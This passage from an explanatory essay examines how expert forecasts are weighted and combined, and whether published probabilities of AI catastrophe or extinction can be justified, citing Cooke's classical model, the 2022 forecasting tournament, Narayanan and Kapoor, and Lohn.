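2. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value with even chances on either side, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. The low and high values mark out a 90% range.
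3. The organiser gives each expert a calibration score. In the long run, 5% of true answers should fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from those shares by luck.
4. The organiser gives each expert a precision score, which is higher the narrower the expert's ranges are.
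5. The organiser multiplies the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the rest get weight in proportion to their products. The cut-off is whichever value makes the panel's combined answers score best on the test questions.
6. On the target question, the panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and p is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The precision score is Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the scale that each interval covers.

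Suppose three experts each answer ten test questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and everyone's middle value is always 50. The experts differ only in how wide they make their ranges. The third column counts the true answers that fell below each expert's range, in its lower part, in its upper part and above it.

| Expert | 90% range | True answers | Calibration | Precision | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
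| A | 20–80 | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 30% |
| B | 40–60 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 70% |
| C | 48–52 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.58 | 0.005 | 0 |

B's four intervals cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the scale, so B's precision is 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.1) = 1.15. B's ranges missed three answers out of ten when they should have missed about one, but B still gets most of the weight because its ranges were a third as wide as A's. C's ranges missed six out of ten. Any cut-off between 0.002 and 0.31 removes C, and C's weight would be under 1% even without a cut-off.

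If the target question is whether a volcano will erupt this year, and A says 20%, B 10% and C 1%, the plain average is about 10% and the weighted average is 13%. The ten questions don't distinguish A from B very well, because a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as B by chance almost a third of the time.

### Do the weights help?

Many real experts resemble C. In 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were well calibrated by this measure, as Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. Each panel had 4 to 21 members, who answered 7 to 17 test questions.

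Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights gave the panel a higher combined score in all but one study, typically 3.4 times as high. This comparison favors performance weights, because they were tuned to those answers. So they set the weights with 80% of each study's test questions, scored the panel on the other 20%, and repeated this for every such split.

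Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, that many wins would happen about one time in a thousand. The typical score with performance weights was 1.44 times the score with equal weights, but the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 7.5 across studies.

The 1.44 reflects both a gain and a loss, since performance weights made the panel about twice as precise as equal weights did, but its calibration score was only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke consider the loss small, because calibration scores within one panel commonly differ by a factor of thousands. Someone who mainly fears an unpleasant surprise might still prefer equal weights, which give wider and better calibrated ranges.

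The result is also a little less convincing because Cooke invented the method and the study judged the panels by the same formula that sets the weights. But Justin Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier analyzed 62 studies using a different measure and found a similar result. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions, though these predictions overlap heavily because they all come from the same 62 studies.

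Some previous tests had found no clear advantage for performance weights. Robert Clemen set the weights using all but one question, predicted the missing answer, and repeated this for each question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of his 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke thinks this method is biased, and gives the example of two experts forecasting a coin. One says it has an 80% chance of landing heads and the other says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. But if the tester removes one tail, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and their combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Likewise, if the tester removes a head, the combined forecast gives that head only a 32% chance. Removing a fifth of the questions at a time should reduce this problem.

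Performance weights helped much more in studies whose best expert was reasonably well calibrated (a typical ratio of 1.54) than in the others (1.14). The number of experts made no detectable difference. The method works by finding the few people who are good at the task, so it can do little for a panel without such people.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

Besides giving some people's forecasts more weight, one can extremise the pooled forecast, which means pushing it away from 50%. One way to do this is to convert the probability to odds and raise the odds to a power greater than 1. A pooled forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, or about 84%.

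Jonathan Baron and colleagues, including Tetlock, gave two justifications for this in a 2014 paper. The first is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Someone whose evidence supports 95% can be wrong by 95 points in one direction but only five in the other, so random errors pull the average, but not the median, towards the middle.

The second justification for extremising is that each forecaster hedges for what they don't know, even if someone else in the group knows it. If three people have each seen a different sign that a merger will go ahead, and each says 70%, the three signs together support a higher figure. This is why the best combined forecast for Kahn's two independent experts is higher than either expert's own. If all three people saw the same sign, the group knows no more than any one of them, and extremising makes its forecast overconfident.

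Squaring the odds of the 5% median from AI Impacts' survey gives about 0.3%. But the 50% in the rule stands in for the probability we would have given before hearing from the experts. Suppose we start at 1%, and two experts with separate evidence each arrive at 5%. Each expert's evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so together they multiply the odds by about 27, which raises 1% to about 22%. The same 5% could therefore justify a much lower number or a much higher one, depending on the starting point. Since many opinions on AI risk seem to come from a few sources, the evidence behind them is probably not separate, and there is little reason to make either adjustment.

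### From test questions to the end of the century

All performance weighting assumes that skill on the test questions carries over to the target question. This is plausible for a volcano, because the test questions can be about the same mountain. But Colson and Cooke could only check whether skill carried over from some test questions to others, because the target answers usually stay unknown. Even then, the advantage fell from 3.4 to 1.44 when the scoring moved to new questions in the same field. AI catastrophe is much further from any test question that an organiser could write today.

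*AIA Forecaster* (2025) says in its review of earlier research that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others. In Tetlock's first study, by contrast, people who forecast well in their own area also did so outside it, though his questions were all about politics and economics over a few years.

The 2022 tournament offers the most direct check for AI, because the same people forecast near-term events and long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with known outcomes to their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy, the groups' median risk estimates did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy.

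A result like this could mean that accurate forecasters disagree about the long run as much as inaccurate ones do, or that the test was too weak to show a connection. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or larger to be statistically significant, so a true correlation of 0.1 would go undetected about three times in four.

The accuracy scores were also noisy, because they rested on a few dozen questions, several of which were correlated. If four-fifths of the variation in the scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and views on risk would appear in the data as about 0.13, probably too small to detect here. The scores also combined different topics, so expecting technology to move fast raised a person's score on AI but lowered it on hydrogen and carbon capture. Scoring people on AI alone would avoid this problem, but the results of the four main AI questions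 largely reflect a single surprise.

So the null result doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to AI risk. But weighting forecasters by their performance in this tournament would leave the pooled estimate roughly where it was, since the weights would not systematically favour high or low numbers. A strong correlation between short-term accuracy and risk estimates would also have been hard to interpret, because expecting little change gives accurate forecasts on most three-year questions, whether or not it is right about the century.

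One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results offered some evidence for the worried side. Scott Alexander had singled out a few forecasters and groups for doing well in his forecasting contests over two years, and the reader noted that two of them, the forecasting team Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The reader, who was also worried about AI, admitted that the sample was tiny and that people who share this concern are more likely to notice such a pattern.

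### Rewarding people for predicting one another

The tournament's reciprocal scores offer another kind of record, of how well participants predicted one another's answers. The people who did best at this gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source the organisers asked about. These are the medians for AI by 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute's account written with Hadshar:

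| Group | Outcome | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | Catastrophe | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 3% | 0.24% |

The last column covers 16 superforecasters and five experts. If people who can predict others' views are also better at predicting events, the low numbers in that column deserve extra weight. The institute has some evidence that the two skills go together on short-range questions, but doesn't know whether they do on long-range ones.

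The scoring may also have favoured people who already agreed with the majority, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. A superforecaster who put extinction from AI at 0.4%, and assumed that other superforecasters would too, would have predicted their median almost perfectly without any special insight. One who put it at 20% and made the same assumption would have been wrong by a factor of about fifty. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the best 16 superforecasters gave estimates well below the group's median.

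The method also doesn't reward people for knowing something that others don't. Suppose an engineer has found a flaw in every existing technique for controlling AI, and nobody else has heard of it. The engineer will best predict the others' answers by ignoring the flaw, so the score shows how well the engineer understands prevailing opinion, not whether the engineer has a good reason to reject it.

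Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raise a further problem in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). The case for rewarding people this way assumes that effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that working it out is also the best way to predict what others will say. The method worked in a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, where there was plenty of evidence. But the 2022 medians are now public, so anyone in a future tournament could look them up, adjust them slightly and score well. Estimates would then converge without anyone having learned more about the risk.

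### Forecasts over decades

*How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), by Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviews past forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more. Muehlhauser concluded that they could teach him little about how well people forecast decades ahead. Most of the forecasts were too vague to judge, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare them with. The Elon canvassing of 2004 had all these faults.

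Public prediction websites supply newer data with probabilities attached. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* examines such data, including forecasts from PredictionBook, but finds too many confounding factors for a confident conclusion. Comparing accuracy across time horizons is difficult partly because people choose what to forecast, and questions about next month differ from questions about the next decade in more than their dates. If long-range forecasts score well, it may be because people mostly make them about easy things.

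The best evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and scored with colleagues in a 2023 paper. Specialists and generalists had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons, but they had no advantage on borders, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as the time range grew longer.

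So expertise can help for as long as 25 years, on some subjects. This is the most encouraging evidence for long-range forecasts, and some reason to listen to specialists. It also suggests a rough test for AI, which is that subjects where specialists clearly do better over three years are more promising for 25-year forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts did better than superforecasters on near-term AI progress, though not on the 38 questions as a whole. But Tetlock's specialists could study countries that had already built a bomb or given one up, and AI catastrophe has no earlier cases.

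### Do extinction probabilities have any basis?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify any probability of extinction from AI well enough that it should persuade a sceptic, and that governments should therefore not act on such numbers. They see three ways to justify a probability, and think all three fail for extinction from AI.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by around 20%. Tetlock has defended this approach even for events that look unique. No country had ever left the euro, but he could compare Greece's leaving with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents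 that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal adds that a trend line of deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk. But that trend line would describe today's systems, and the worry is about future ones.

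The second way is to calculate from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't tell us whether people could control such an AI.

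Without past cases or a theory to draw on, a forecaster can only point to a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why that can't help. Someone who is excellent at predicting elections would not convince us that aliens will land within a year, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. A track record is also very weak evidence of how well someone estimates tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that we would need about a trillion forecasts to be confident of telling from Brier scores which forecaster is better.

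That number is so large mainly because the two forecasters predict different events, and luck in which events they get outweighs the small difference in skill. If both predicted the same events, about 80,000 would be enough, and only the 800 or so with a true probability below 1% would help tell the forecasters apart. Large exaggerations take fewer events to detect. Among 300 unrelated events that each have a 1% chance, at least one will happen 95% of the time. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, that would be evidence that the forecasts were too high.

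In principle, we can therefore detect a habit of overestimating rare events, and the Forecasting Research Institute is working on ways to improve forecasts of low probabilities. The point about aliens is harder to answer, because a forecaster who passed a test on 800 rare events would have shown skill with floods, coups and bank failures, and we would still have to assume that this skill carried over to AI.

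Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to enter the field. A weaker reason they give is that unsure forecasters should report the high end of their range, because some scoring rules punish a probability that is too low much more harshly than one that is too high. But suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The right single number is the average, about 1%, which is a hundred times the more likely value. Scoring rules such as the Brier score reward that answer, and it is the number to use when weighing costs against benefits, so reporting it is not a bias.

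They deliberately leave underestimates aside because, in their view, only those who want governments to restrict people's freedom must justify their numbers. This argument about the burden of proof has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

They wrote in 2024 that if we trust anyone's estimates, we should trust the forecasting specialists' and not the AI experts'. The first scores from the 2022 tournament, published in 2025, did not support this.

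#### The case for guessing anyway

Grace agrees that trustworthy quantitative models would be better than guesses, but in the AI Impacts FAQ she replies that governments have to guess in any case. An official who decides whether to rush or regulate a technology is betting on the size of its benefits and harms, and not writing down a probability only makes the guess harder to see and criticise. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is in charge. She recommends responding to such guesses with urgent, more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. Grace and colleagues likewise write that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among AI researchers, and that readers should combine the survey with hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of forecasting specialists.

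Refusing to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe doesn't avoid the need to take a position on it. A government that does nothing is acting as if the probability is low enough to ignore, and that judgement has no reference class or theory behind it either. But this doesn't show that the survey's guesses are better than the official's. Averaging helps if researchers make different mistakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers may share the same one.

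A reader made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They recommend policies that are helpful overall even if the risk is negligible, and assert that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. The reader asked how they could be confident of that when nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because their strong case against risk estimates also applies to their own forecast about restrictions.

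Another reader pointed out a problem that affects every poll on the subject. The chance of an asteroid disaster has a clear meaning if we leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid. We can't leave human action out of the chance of an AI disaster in the same way, because without it there would be no AI, and companies work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making a good product. Two researchers who give 2% and 20% may agree about everything except how much safety work to assume. Surveys could reduce this ambiguity by asking about specified levels of safety effort, as LEAP asks about slow and rapid progress.

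The most recent contribution, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tries to keep numerical estimates while showing how little evidence supports them. It uses the example of a six-sided die of which we have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The evidence guarantees only one star, so our *belief* that a star will come up is 1/6. All three hidden faces might have stars, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If we assume that the hidden faces resemble those we have seen, the *probability* is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility measures our ignorance, and it narrows as we see more faces.

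Lohn applies this to the worried participants in the institute's smaller project, who began with a median of 25% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Someone might say 25% because a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe and three-quarters points to safety. Another person might also say 25% because 0.1% points to catastrophe, 0.3% to safety, and the remaining 99.6% is ignorance. For the first, the plausibility of catastrophe is 25%, and for the second it is 99.7%. Lohn therefore proposes that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

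These questions would separate people who have evidence of safety from people who have no evidence at all, which a single percentage can't do. Evidence of safety is a reason to weigh the danger against the benefits now, while having no evidence is a reason to pay for research. But the answers would still be judgements that nobody can score, and a government told that a catastrophe had a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% would still have to decide how much to spend on preventing it.
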